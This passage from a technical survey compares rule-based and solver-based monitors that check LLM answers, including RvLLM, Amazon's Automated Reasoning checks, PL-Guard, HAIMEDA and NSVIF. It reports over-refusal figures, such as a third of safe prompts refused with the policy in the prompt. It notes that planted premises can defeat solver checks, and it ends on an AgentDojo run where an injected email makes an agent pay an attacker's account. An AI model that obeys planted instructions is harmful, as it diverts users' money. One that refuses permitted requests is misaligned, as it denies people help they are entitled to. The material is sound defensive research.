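Traditional forward chaining accepts only a restricted kind of rule, the Horn clause. RvLLM also gives negated literals their own nodes, which it needs in order to enforce bans. The gum rule for Alex is

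InRailway(Alex) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(Alex)

Alex is on the train, so the program adds ¬ChewGum(Alex) to the true list and ChewGum(Alex) to the false list. But ChewGum(Alex) is already on the true list, because the text describes Alex chewing. ChewGum(Alex) is now on both lists, so RvLLM reports a violation.

The same rule also yields ¬ChewGum(stranger). Unlike the fact that 152 is greater than 151.2, which follows from algebra, this literal is guaranteed to be true only if the stranger is obeying the law, because a person can chew gum despite a ban.

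In the last step, RvLLM turns each new fact into a question for the model under test. In the example the question is whether 152 is greater than 151.2. If the model answers no, it has contradicted what follows from its own first answer. (Zhang and colleagues print this question with the numbers the wrong way round, so that "no" becomes the correct reply.)

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not what. Here the first answer was right and the second was wrong, so it would be a mistake to withhold the first. The procedure is more useful when the model starts by claiming that 15.12 is larger than 15.2, perhaps because 12 is more than 2. The rule then implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. When asked whether it is, the model will probably notice that 151 is less than 152 and answer no, which exposes the original error. If the model makes the same mistake both times, its answers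 agree and RvLLM finds nothing. Ordinary code can compare two decimals, but the follow-up question is worth asking in domains where experts can write rules and no program can calculate the answer.

### What forward chaining cannot derive

A rule fires only when the program knows that all of its conditions are true. Suppose the chapter on business accounts in the bank's manual requires a receipt for every payment, and the chapter on private accounts requires one too:

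Business(p) ⇒ Receipt(p)

¬Business(p) ⇒ Receipt(p)

Every payment therefore needs a receipt. But if the conversation doesn't show what kind of account the customer has, Business(p) is unknown and neither rule fires. RvLLM then doesn't derive Receipt(p), so an answer that no receipt is needed passes the check.

The rules "a implies c" and "not a implies c" together make c true whether a is true or false, but forward chaining can't derive c while a is unknown. A solver can, by assuming that c is false and looking for a value of a that satisfies both rules. If a is true, the first rule requires c, and if a is false, the second does. Neither value works, so c must be true.

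Forward chaining also never infers that a rule's condition is false because its conclusion is false. If all eligible customers are adults and Ben is not an adult, then Ben is not eligible, but RvLLM's graph has no arrow from "not an adult" to "not eligible". A programmer could fix this by adding the contrapositive ¬b ⇒ ¬a for every rule a ⇒ b. This would also catch the wrong answer about receipts. The answer asserts ¬Receipt(p), so the contrapositive of the first rule gives ¬Business(p). The second rule then gives Receipt(p), which contradicts the answer.

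Even with contrapositives, the method can miss contradictions. For example, no combination of values satisfies all four of the rules a implies b, a implies ¬b, ¬a implies b, and ¬a implies ¬b, yet none of them fires, forwards or backwards, until the program assumes a value for a or b. Solvers make such assumptions and withdraw them when they fail. This can take exponential time in the worst case, whereas forward chaining takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule set, but the difference hardly matters for a few dozen rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RvLLM has a single reasoning strategy and plan to add others. Until then, any contradiction it reports does follow from the facts and rules it used, but finding none is weak evidence that an answer complies.

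### Three verdicts from a solver

A check with a solver uses the rules R, the premises P and the claim C. The premises describe the situation, and the claim is what the assistant asserts about it. The solver tests two combinations:

- If R, P and ¬C cannot all hold, the rules and premises prove the claim.
- If R, P and C cannot all hold, they refute it.

If the claim could be either true or false when the rules and premises hold, it is undetermined. To test whether the claim is proven, the checker searches for a counterexample, as in formal verification. Here, a counterexample is a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false.

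AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses a rule about parental leave in its documentation, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*:

FullTime ∧ Months > 12 ⇒ Eligible

Here Months is the number of complete months that the employee has worked. With this as the only rule, four conversations give the following verdicts:

| Premises | Claim | Can R, P and ¬C all hold? | Can R, P and C all hold? | Verdict |
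|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | No | Yes | Proved |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Yes | No | Refuted |
| 18 months | Eligible | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| Full-time, 6 months | Eligible | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |

In the third conversation, the employee hasn't said whether they work full-time. The solver can construct a full-time employee who is eligible and a part-time employee who isn't, so the assistant should ask about the difference between them.

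The fourth verdict may look like a mistake, since most people would conclude that six months is too short. But the rule only states who is eligible and leaves open whether anyone else is. To refute the claim, the specification needs a second rule in the other direction:

Eligible ⇒ FullTime ∧ Months > 12

With this rule, R, P and C can no longer all be true. Whoever adds it must be sure that no other page of the handbook grants leave on different grounds, such as adoption.

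A program should first check that R and P are compatible, because contradictory premises would let the solver both prove and refute the same claim. For example, if an employee says they are both full-time and not full-time, R and P cannot hold together, and adding more formulas cannot change that. Both tests therefore succeed.

Allen and colleagues avoid the problem by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about one thing doesn't make everything else provable. They tried it on 228 statements about drug safety and 712 more that followed from them. The program found 92 contradictions that pointed to medically significant errors, such as the inference that opioids are not addictive, and could still reason about the rest.

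Solvers are particularly useful when a policy involves arithmetic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the technical paper by An, Bayless and colleagues behind Amazon's service, gives the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits in sets of five, at $0.60 per credit. Each credit counts as a dollar towards up to half of the fee, but visitors who use credits can get a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

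A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Without credits, the chatbot is right, because the fee is $37.50 less 40%, or $22.50, and the processing charge and tax bring it to $35.75. With 15 credits, the fee is $38.125, of which the credits cover $15. The senior pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax, so $35.40 is enough. The solver found this purchase although nobody had mentioned credits, and returned "undetermined" with one scenario in which the senior gets in and one in which they don't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

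### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon released its service for general use in August 2025 and announced it in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (AWS, 2025). The service is part of Guardrails, a set of filters in Bedrock, AWS's platform for running LLMs. An and colleagues describe it as the first such product from a major cloud provider to include automated reasoning.

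A customer starts by uploading a policy document. An LLM translates it passage by passage into variables and rules for an SMT solver, and tries again when a formula is malformed. The program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing in different passages. An and colleagues ran this on a 274-page document and obtained 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. They don't estimate how many of those rules were right.

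The customer can review the result in several ways. A report links each rule to the statements in the document that support it, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. Templates turn the formulas into structured English for people who don't read logic, without using an LLM, which might introduce new errors. The customer can also write questions and answers with the expected verdicts, or let the solver generate scenarios and mark each one as possible or impossible under the policy.

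According to AWS, variable descriptions affect how conversations are translated more than anything else. If the description of tenureMonths is just "How long the employee has worked", the LLM may not convert "2 years" into 24. A better description specifies complete months of continuous employment, explains the conversion and sets the value to 0 for new hires.

When the assistant has answered a question, several LLMs independently translate the question and answer into premises and claims. A solver compares the translations and gives each premise-claim pair a confidence score, which is the share of translations that support it. By default, An and colleagues require all three translations to agree. The service then returns one or more findings, each of which has one of seven types:

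| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises prove the claim |
| INVALID | The rules and premises refute the claim |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim can be true or false |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises conflict with the rules or with each other, or the rules themselves conflict |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few translations agree |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the logic exceeds the service's limits |
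| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text doesn't fit the policy's variables |

A VALID finding includes the rules that support the claim, and an INVALID finding includes the rules that the claim breaks. The service never blocks an answer, so the bank's program has to act on the findings.

That program can easily lose a warning. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* includes sample code that reduces several findings to the most severe one and ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as less severe than VALID. An answer with one proved claim and one that the service couldn't translate therefore counts as valid overall. Developers can also skip the check by accident. On two of the three interfaces, a request without the right tags succeeds unchecked and returns no error, and the only sign is a usage counter that stays at zero.

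The service also has practical limits. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a limit of 50,000 characters per source document, so the bank would have to split its manual and merge the parts. The service handles only US English. It can check an answer only once it is complete, so the assistant can't display its reply word by word.

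*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026), also by Amazon researchers, puts the extracted rules into the prompt of an agent that answers questions about companies' finances, and runs no solver afterwards. The rules raised the share of factually correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. Skipping the solver avoids the delay, but the agent may not follow a rule, and no answer comes with a proof.

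### What "up to 99% accuracy" refers to

AWS has advertised the 99% figure in several wordings. In the launch announcement, it promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" without defining the term. Cook, an Amazon researcher and co-author of the technical paper, repeated the number in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), also without defining it. By June 2026, the wording in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) was "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses".

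The measurement that fits the number is what the researchers call soundness. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in the first version of the technical paper, reported that it exceeded 99%. The later version by An and colleagues defines it as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The researchers tested the service on questions with conditional answers about 59 documents. Of the 563 answers, 377 were correct. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. They ran each case three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service approved a wrong answer in 10 of those decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%.

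It also approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers in this test, a recall of 14.9%. Its accuracy as most people understand the term, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. AWS's wording from June 2026 is therefore misleading.

Soundness has a further weakness as a measure, which An and colleagues acknowledge: it rewards abstention. A program that never approves anything has a soundness of 100%. In this test, a program that approved everything would still have reached 67%. Precision, the share of approvals that are right, avoids the problem, and it separates the service much less clearly from its rivals:

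| Method | Soundness | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 10 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 27 |
| LLM judges, three verdicts must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% | 30 |
| One LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 49 |

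About one in 18 of the solver's approvals was wrong, compared with one in 13 or 14 for the LLM judges. That gap could be due to chance, because there were so few wrong approvals and each case was run three times. The only other method above 99% soundness was LINC, an academic system that translates text into logic for a theorem prover. It approved one wrong answer, but it recognized only 6.6% of the correct ones and gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 runs.

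An and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that companies running chatbots want to know how likely a given customer is to receive a wrong approval, and that an answer without approval can still go to a person or back to the LLM for revision. Suppose the bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, 500 of them wrong, and the measured rates hold. The service would approve about 1,415 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so roughly one approval in 158 would be wrong, but it would leave more than 8,500 answers without approval, nearly all of them correct. The single judge with extended thinking would approve about 5,200 correct answers and 44 wrong ones, or one wrong approval in 120. The solver's advantage is clearest where a wrong approval would do serious harm and the bank has another way to handle the answers left without approval.

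All of these results come from rules that nobody had reviewed. In a small case study on an airline's refund policy, An and colleagues compared unreviewed rules with a version people had spent several hours correcting. On 62 test answers, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to zero. The gain in recall is encouraging, though the reviewers had used some of the tests while correcting the rules. The drop in wrong approvals is less informative because only 18 of the answers were wrong. Even if the corrected rules approved 15% of wrong answers in general, a sample of 18 would show no wrong approvals about one time in twenty.

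The review also showed how a translation can miss an exception. The airline's policy first denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later grants one to passengers the airline refused to let on board. The LLM had turned both passages into rules without exceptions. When a passenger asked about being denied boarding, the two rules gave opposite results, so the service returned IMPOSSIBLE, which led the reviewers to the mistake.

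### Why the proof starts after extraction

AWS's documentation divides a check into two steps. First, LLMs translate the text, and they may make errors. Then a solver checks the translation. The solver's step is mathematically sound, so a correct translation leads to a correct verdict, but the proof does not show that the translation is correct.

An employee who joined six months ago might write that they will have worked there for 18 months when the baby arrives. If the assistant replies that they are already eligible for leave, and the LLMs extract FullTime, Months = 18 and the claim Eligible, the solver returns VALID. The proof is correct for an employee with 18 months of service, but this one has six. An and colleagues list implied time references like this among the causes of wrong translations.

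*FOL-Proof* (2026) defines precisely when a translation into logic is faithful. A sentence N has a set of admissible interpretations I₁, …, Iₘ, each written as a formula. A translation φ is faithful if it is equivalent to at least one of them, meaning that both formulas are true in exactly the same situations. A solver can often decide whether two formulas are equivalent, but it needs the admissible interpretations first. *FOL-Proof* describes a checker that derives them from the sentence, certifies a translation that matches one, and abstains when the result is inconclusive. A certified translation may still not be what the speaker meant, because a sentence can have several admissible interpretations and the translation only has to match one.

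Round trips, like the one Hall and Eiers used on the dialysis requirements, are another way to look for errors. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, adds a repair step. If the two formulas aren't equivalent, the program tries to find which translation went wrong (into logic, back into English or into logic again) and repairs it. If they are equivalent, that is evidence that the translation is faithful, but it isn't proof.

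Amazon's requirement that three translations agree reduces wrong approvals, but by much less than it would if the translations' errors were independent. With a single translation, the service approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, or 4.8%. When three had to agree, it approved 10. If each translation had independently caused a wrong approval 4.8% of the time, all three would have done so in about one case in 9,000. The LLMs must often have made the same mistake, or the mistake was in the rules, which all three translations share.

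A solver also assumes its premises are true. If a customer claims to work full-time, the solver reasons about a full-time employee. Only the employer's records can show whether the claim is true, and an application can add those records to the text it submits. AWS warns that the service does not protect against prompt injection, because it validates whatever it receives. A false premise planted in an email could therefore lead to a valid proof of a false claim.

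Finally, a proof covers only the claims that fit the policy's variables. In an example from AWS, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may return VALID. It will probably list the fake note among the premises it couldn't translate, so the application has to read that list as well as the verdict. A human reviewer can also use the list and the extracted facts to check the translation, which the solver can't do. Someone who sees "Months = 18" next to the employee's message can spot the mistake without knowing any logic.

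## What checks on answers have caught and missed

The number of errors a monitor finds depends on the task, the rules and the LLM that extracts the facts. Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM in three experiments on thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025: seven versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, two of Google's Gemini 2.0, and DeepSeek-V3. Current models are several generations newer, so the results are better evidence of how such checks fail than of how often today's assistants make mistakes.

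### Railway scenarios

In the first experiment, each model read 304 short scenarios and had to decide whether anyone in them broke Singapore's rapid transit regulations. The scenarios came from *ALI-Agent* (2024), a project that uses an agent to test how well LLMs' judgements match human values. RvLLM checked the same scenarios against the 31 encoded regulations, and the model under test also extracted the facts. The combined system raised an alarm if either the model or RvLLM found a violation. Five of the thirteen results were:

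| Model | Detection rate, model alone | Detection rate with RvLLM | False alarms among 23 safe scenarios, alone | False alarms with RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.0% | 61.2% | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 3 | 4 |

Adding RvLLM raised the detection rate of all thirteen models, by between 15.7 and 50.2 percentage points. The rate could not have fallen, because the combined system flags every scenario that either the model or RvLLM flags. For the same reason, adding a second checker cannot lower the false-alarm rate on harmless scenarios. If a coin toss had replaced RvLLM as the second checker, GPT-4.1's detection rate would still have risen from 57.7% to about 79%, close to the 81.1% it reached with RvLLM.

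But RvLLM clearly did better than chance, since a coin flip would also have flagged about half of the safe scenarios, while RvLLM added one false alarm for GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it caught about 80% of the violations that the model had missed. With GPT-4.1 nano it caught only about 21%, probably because a model that weak is also poor at extraction. Across all thirteen models, RvLLM added twelve false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccurate or incomplete extraction.

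There were too few safe scenarios to measure the false alarm rate well. Zhang and colleagues report 24, but their percentages fit 23. For example, they report 91.3% for some models, which is 21 out of 23, whereas 22 out of 24 would be 91.7%. A single scenario changes the rate by more than four percentage points. Seven models showed no added false alarms, but this is weak evidence of a low rate, because a checker that wrongly flags 12% of safe scenarios would flag none of 23 about one time in nineteen. The mix of scenarios is also unlike ordinary use, since more than nine in ten contained a violation.

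A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues don't describe a comparison run with the regulations in the model's prompt. RvLLM gave the system both the content of 31 regulations and a program that applies them. If the model did badly because it didn't know the regulations, adding them to the prompt might have achieved much of the same gain without the program.

### Comparing decimals

The second experiment used 100 questions about which of two numbers is larger, generated in a way that makes errors more likely. RvLLM had only the multiplication rule, which it applied at Level 2 before sending its follow-up question.

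RvLLM reached a verdict on 1,196 of the 1,300 answers. Of these, 122 were wrong, and RvLLM caught 118 of them. The paper's text mentions three missed errors, but its table lists four. RvLLM also raised 14 false alarms on the 1,074 correct answers, a rate of 1.3%. These are the best results of the three experiments, but ordinary code can do this task.

The number of errors varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and DeepSeek-V3 made 70 of the 122 errors. Qwen 2.5 14B made three, and seven of the ten alarms RvLLM raised about its answers were false. Some false alarms arose because the model answered the original question correctly but got the follow-up question wrong.

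Of the 104 answers without a verdict, 100 came from Qwen 2.5 7B, which failed to extract the facts from any of the questions. The same model had extracted facts from the railway scenarios well enough to raise its detection rate by 45 points, so success on one kind of text does not guarantee success on another. An application that counts a failed extraction as a pass would let all 100 answers through unchecked.

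### Exam questions and three sources of misses

For the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 40 inequalities from A-level mathematics papers and checked the models' step-by-step solutions. They wrote three sets of rules for common mistakes, one for errors in factorization, one for errors in the analysis of intervals, and one for failures to check endpoints or critical points. To solve (x − 1)/(x − 3) ≤ 0, for example, a student must find the sign of the fraction in each of the intervals separated by the critical points 1 and 3, then check the points themselves, because 1 belongs to the solution and 3 does not.

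DeepSeek-V3 extracted the facts for all twelve models tested. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the check with a weaker extractor, Qwen 2.5 32B. They examined only wrong solutions, so the experiment did not measure how often the check flags correct ones.

Their headline figure is a detection rate of 52.2%, which RvLLM reached on the solutions of Qwen 2.5 7B. That model got 23 questions wrong. In 15 cases the mistake broke one of the encoded rules, and RvLLM caught 12 of those. The rate is therefore a product of two quite different numbers:

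12/23 = 15/23 × 12/15

The first factor, 65.2%, is coverage, the share of errors that any rule addresses. The second, 80%, is the detection rate among the errors that the rules cover. Over all twelve models the figures were lower:

| Kind of error | Wrong solutions | Caught with DeepSeek-V3 as extractor | Caught with Qwen 2.5 32B as extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Intervals | 22 | 21 | 8 |
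| Endpoints or critical points | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| No encoded rule applied | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 144 | 45 | 23 |

The rules covered 61 of the 144 errors (42.4%). With the better extractor, RvLLM caught 73.8% of those, or 31.3% of all errors. No extractor or solver could have caught the other 83 errors, because nobody had written rules for them. Zhang and colleagues left the specification incomplete on purpose to see what it could do. A bank that has encoded only part of its policy manual is in the same position, but it doesn't know the number in the fourth row.

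The two right-hand columns show the effect of extraction, since only the LLM that read the solutions changed between them. With the same rules, solutions and reasoning program, the number of errors caught fell from 45 to 23. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 12 to 5. In three further cases (one with DeepSeek-V3, two with the weaker extractor), RvLLM raised an alarm because of a misreading, but the solution was wrong for another reason.

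A miss can also come from the reasoning program, since forward chaining overlooks some valid conclusions. RvLLM missed 16 covered errors with DeepSeek-V3, and Zhang and colleagues don't separate those caused by reasoning from those caused by faulty extraction. An engineer can tell the two apart by entering the correct facts by hand and running the program again. If it now raises an alarm, extraction was at fault. Otherwise, the fault lies in the reasoning or in a rule that doesn't mean what its author intended.

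This is worth doing for a sample of missed errors before spending money on improvements, because a better LLM will not help with errors that no rule covers, and adding rules will not help if the extractor misreads the text.

### Keeping the extractor's doubt

RvLLM treats a fact that is probably true like one that is certain. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep the doubt as a number. Their system decides whether a chatbot's reply helps with something harmful, or needlessly refuses something harmless. For each predicate it gives an LLM the request, the reply and the predicate's description, and asks whether the predicate is true. It doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads off the probabilities q_T and q_F that the LLM assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word, and computes

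p = q_T / (q_T + q_F)

These numbers go into ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. In simplified form, two of the rules are:

HarmfulRequest ∧ HarmfulReply ⇒ UnsafeCompliance

BenignContext ∧ Refusal ⇒ OverRefusal

In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the model refused. The LLM assigned probabilities of 0.867 to Refusal and 0.621 to BenignContext. Their product, about 0.54, exceeds the system's threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard instructed the model to answer. If a rule for unsafe compliance exceeds the threshold, it takes priority and the model must refuse or rewrite its reply. If no rule exceeds the threshold, PL-Guard keeps the original reply.

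Multiplying the probabilities of a rule's conditions makes longer rules harder to trigger. Two conditions with a probability of 0.7 each give 0.49, just too little for an alarm. Combining evidence across rules would make alarms easier to trigger. Eight independent rules with a probability of only 0.1 each would together give 0.57, enough for an alarm even though each rule is unlikely to apply. PL-Guard avoids such alarms by acting on the strongest single rule.

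Chatterji and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. All the replies came from Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters, and a newer model from the Qwen family marked them:

| Method | Unsafe prompts that got harmful help | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
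| Model alone | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12 seconds |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 15 seconds |
| LLM judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33 seconds |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30 seconds |

The second row gives the comparison that the railway experiment lacked. Putting the policy in the prompt stopped every harmful reply, but the model also refused a third of the safe prompts. PL-Guard stopped nearly as many harmful replies with less than half as many needless refusals, so here the separate program had an advantage over putting the rules in the prompt. But the test used only one small, old model, and a more capable one might follow the same policy with better judgement.

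PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful replies than the LLM judge but refused 23 more safe prompts. This trade-off gets worse as unsafe requests become rarer. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are unsafe and the measured rates hold, PL-Guard would prevent five or six more harmful replies than the judge and refuse about 910 more safe requests. That is roughly 165 extra refusals for each additional harmful reply prevented. The true number would be lower, because XSTest's safe prompts are chosen to provoke refusals. A provider of medical or chemical information might accept this, but a bank's customers would probably complain. A different threshold would change the balance, but Chatterji and colleagues report results only for a threshold of 0.5.

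The measured rate of harmful replies also depends on how the replies are marked. With the LLM judge checking answers, the rate was 6.0% when the Qwen model marked the replies, but 38.5% when a simple program searched them for phrases of refusal. Chatterji and colleagues consider that program too crude to rely on, and they treat the Qwen model's marks as estimates too.

More detailed rules helped a little. With 4 predicates, PL-Guard let through 4 harmful replies out of 200, and with 16 it let through 1. Going from 16 to 24 predicates changed neither error rate.

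It can be hard to assign a miss to a single cause. In one case, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, and the reply explained which government office to contact. The LLM put the probability of a harmful request at 0.060 and of a harmful reply at 0.107. From these inputs, ProbLog correctly calculated a 0.006 probability of unsafe compliance and left the reply unchanged. This looks like an extraction error, but the LLM had to judge a privacy question using a general predicate about harm. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates to the rules for records about third parties and for the user's authorization. They also consider the benchmark's label debatable, since pointing someone to the responsible office is arguably safe.

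### Matching the check to the kind of claim

A system can check dates and numbers with ordinary code and leave only the rest to a language model, whereas the experiments so far use one method for everything in a text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system of this kind that helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices. Confidentiality rules prevent the expert from sending case files to a cloud service, so HAIMEDA runs locally, using an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned on 899 earlier reports.

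HAIMEDA first checks the input. The model doesn't start writing about the damage until the expert has entered either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party concerned. Across 100 test runs, this check found every missing requirement, as expected of a program that looks for empty fields.

After the model has written a chapter, HAIMEDA compares it with the source material. It finds dates, numbers and identifiers by their pattern and compares them exactly, allowing for format, so that 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. For whole statements, it combines several measures of similarity. Some count shared words, and others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Sigloch and Benzmüller inserted false content into some texts and removed important content from others:

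| Content | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

Exact comparison still missed 17% of the invented values. Comparing two dates can hardly go wrong, so most of these misses probably arose during extraction, which can fail even without an LLM when a pattern doesn't recognize a value in the text. Statements are harder to check than values because a false one can closely resemble a true one. "The pump failed after the fall" and "the pump failed before the fall" differ by one word, but the insurer may be liable in only one case.

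The tests included correct statements as controls, but Sigloch and Benzmüller don't report how many of them HAIMEDA flagged, so readers can't tell whether 72% is good. The study of its practical use was small, with one expert who wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. The final review took twice as long with HAIMEDA, which used up part of the time saved in writing, but total working time still fell by 30%.

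*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives much clearer evidence for dividing the work between an LLM and code. Its system, NSVIF, checks whether a text obeys the instructions in the prompt, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a positive tone. An LLM splits the instructions into separate constraints and writes a logical formula that combines them. The LLM then writes a short Python program for each constraint that code can test, and judges tone and topic itself. Finally, a solver evaluates the formula.

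Su and colleagues built a test set of 820 English writing tasks, in which 429 texts broke an instruction and 391 complied. They compared NSVIF with several other methods, all using GPT-4.1:

| Method | Violations missed (of 429) | Compliant texts flagged (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 347 | 2 |
| LLM judge with an automatically optimized prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Three LLM roles that debate the verdict | 117 | 60 |
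| NSVIF without Python checks | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 |

The paper calls a missed violation a false positive, the opposite of the usual convention for monitors. The plain judge missed four out of five violations, often because a text had the right topic and tone but the wrong number of words, and GPT-4.1 estimates length instead of counting. Optimizing the prompt made the judge much more likely to flag any text, but not much better at distinguishing texts that violated the constraints from those that didn't. The last two rows differ only in what checks the countable constraints, and using code for those checks removed most of the remaining missed violations and false alarms.

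None of NSVIF's mistakes came from the solver. In all 23 misses, GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checking program, and the altered version complied with the instructions. Passing the text to the program directly could prevent this. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 were wrong judgements about tone or topic, 4 followed a failure to write working code, one came from an instruction the model made up, and one came from another copying error.

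Like RvLLM, NSVIF needs a capable model. With the small GPT-4o-mini, it wrongly flagged about three quarters of the compliant texts. That model put at least one constraint in the wrong group in 508 of the 820 tasks. For instance, to check that a text was about education, it would write a program that searched for the word "education". NSVIF's verdicts were still correct slightly more often than the plain judge's (60.4% against 54.1%), but neither is much better than guessing.

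### The objection from stronger models

A bank may not need to write rules if the next model will make fewer mistakes. Current models would have little trouble comparing two decimals or solving an A-level inequality, so two of RvLLM's three experiments no longer reflect a real need. In Mazza and Levi's tests of compiled policies, GPT-5.5, a large model, scored higher without compiled rules than a small model did with them.

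Su and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. With GPT-4.1, NSVIF gave the right verdict in 95.0% of cases and the plain judge in 57.4%. With DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, NSVIF was right in 86.0% of cases and the judge in 79.6%. The gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 6 because the judge improved and NSVIF did worse. NSVIF did worse because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly rejected more texts for their tone or topic.

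A monitor also becomes less useful as the model it checks makes fewer mistakes. On decimals, RvLLM detected about 97% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 1.3% of correct ones. At those rates, about nine alarms in ten are real if the model gets one answer in ten wrong. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, 10,000 answers produce about 10 real alarms and 130 false ones. The monitor can therefore become a nuisance on a stronger model unless its false alarm rate falls as fast as the model's error rate.

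The objection is less convincing where a correct verdict isn't enough. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examines how LLMs explain security flaws in program code. In one example, a model correctly reported that a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it, but attributed the error to a function that doesn't release that memory. A programmer who trusted the explanation would repair the wrong line. The researchers read explanations by four state-of-the-art models and found rates of 55–61% for factual errors in outside knowledge and 19–34% for unverifiable assumptions about the code. To address this, they make the model set out its reasoning in a fixed structure that a program can audit. More generally, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Know Your Limits* that it remains unclear whether LLMs' strong results on reasoning tasks reflect faithful inference or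 a heuristic approximation of it.

A bank that refuses a payment has to give the right reason as well as the right answer. A rule-based check records which rule it applied and which facts it used, so a reviewer can compare both with the manual. That record is useful even if the model alone would have given the same answer.

Stronger models also improve the checks. The comparison of extractors in the inequality experiment and NSVIF's failure with GPT-4o-mini both suggest that weak language understanding is much of what limits these systems. A bank that replaces its assistant's model can also use the new one for extraction, but some mistakes are likely to persist in both roles, because a model that misunderstands a customer's sentence when answering may misunderstand it again when extracting the facts.

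A model's training data can't include an approval threshold that a bank lowered last week, so someone has to supply the new number in the prompt or in a coded rule. Putting it in the prompt is easier, and a strong model will usually apply it correctly. But GPT-5.5's verdicts often varied between repetitions in Mazza and Levi's tests, whereas a line of code that compares an amount with the threshold gives the same result every time.

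Researchers could settle whether formal checks help current models by giving one the complete rules in its prompt, then measuring how many of its remaining errors a check catches and how many false alarms it adds. None of these studies did this with a model from the past year. Until someone does, the case for checks is strongest for amounts, dates, thresholds and required approvals, where code is exact and takes little compute, and the facts are often already in a database. It is weakest for tone, topic and general harmfulness, because an LLM has to make the decisive judgement even if a solver processes it afterwards.

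## Checking sequences of actions against rules about order, time and origin

An agent that sends payments needs more than checks on its answers, because whether a tool call is safe often depends on what came before it. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with two banking runs from AgentDojo. In both, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money, and the lookup lists earlier payments to a supplier's account. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains an invoice from the supplier, and the agent sends the money to that account. In the attacked run, the inbox contains a planted instruction to "pay the March difference", and the agent sends the money to an account number that appears only in the email.

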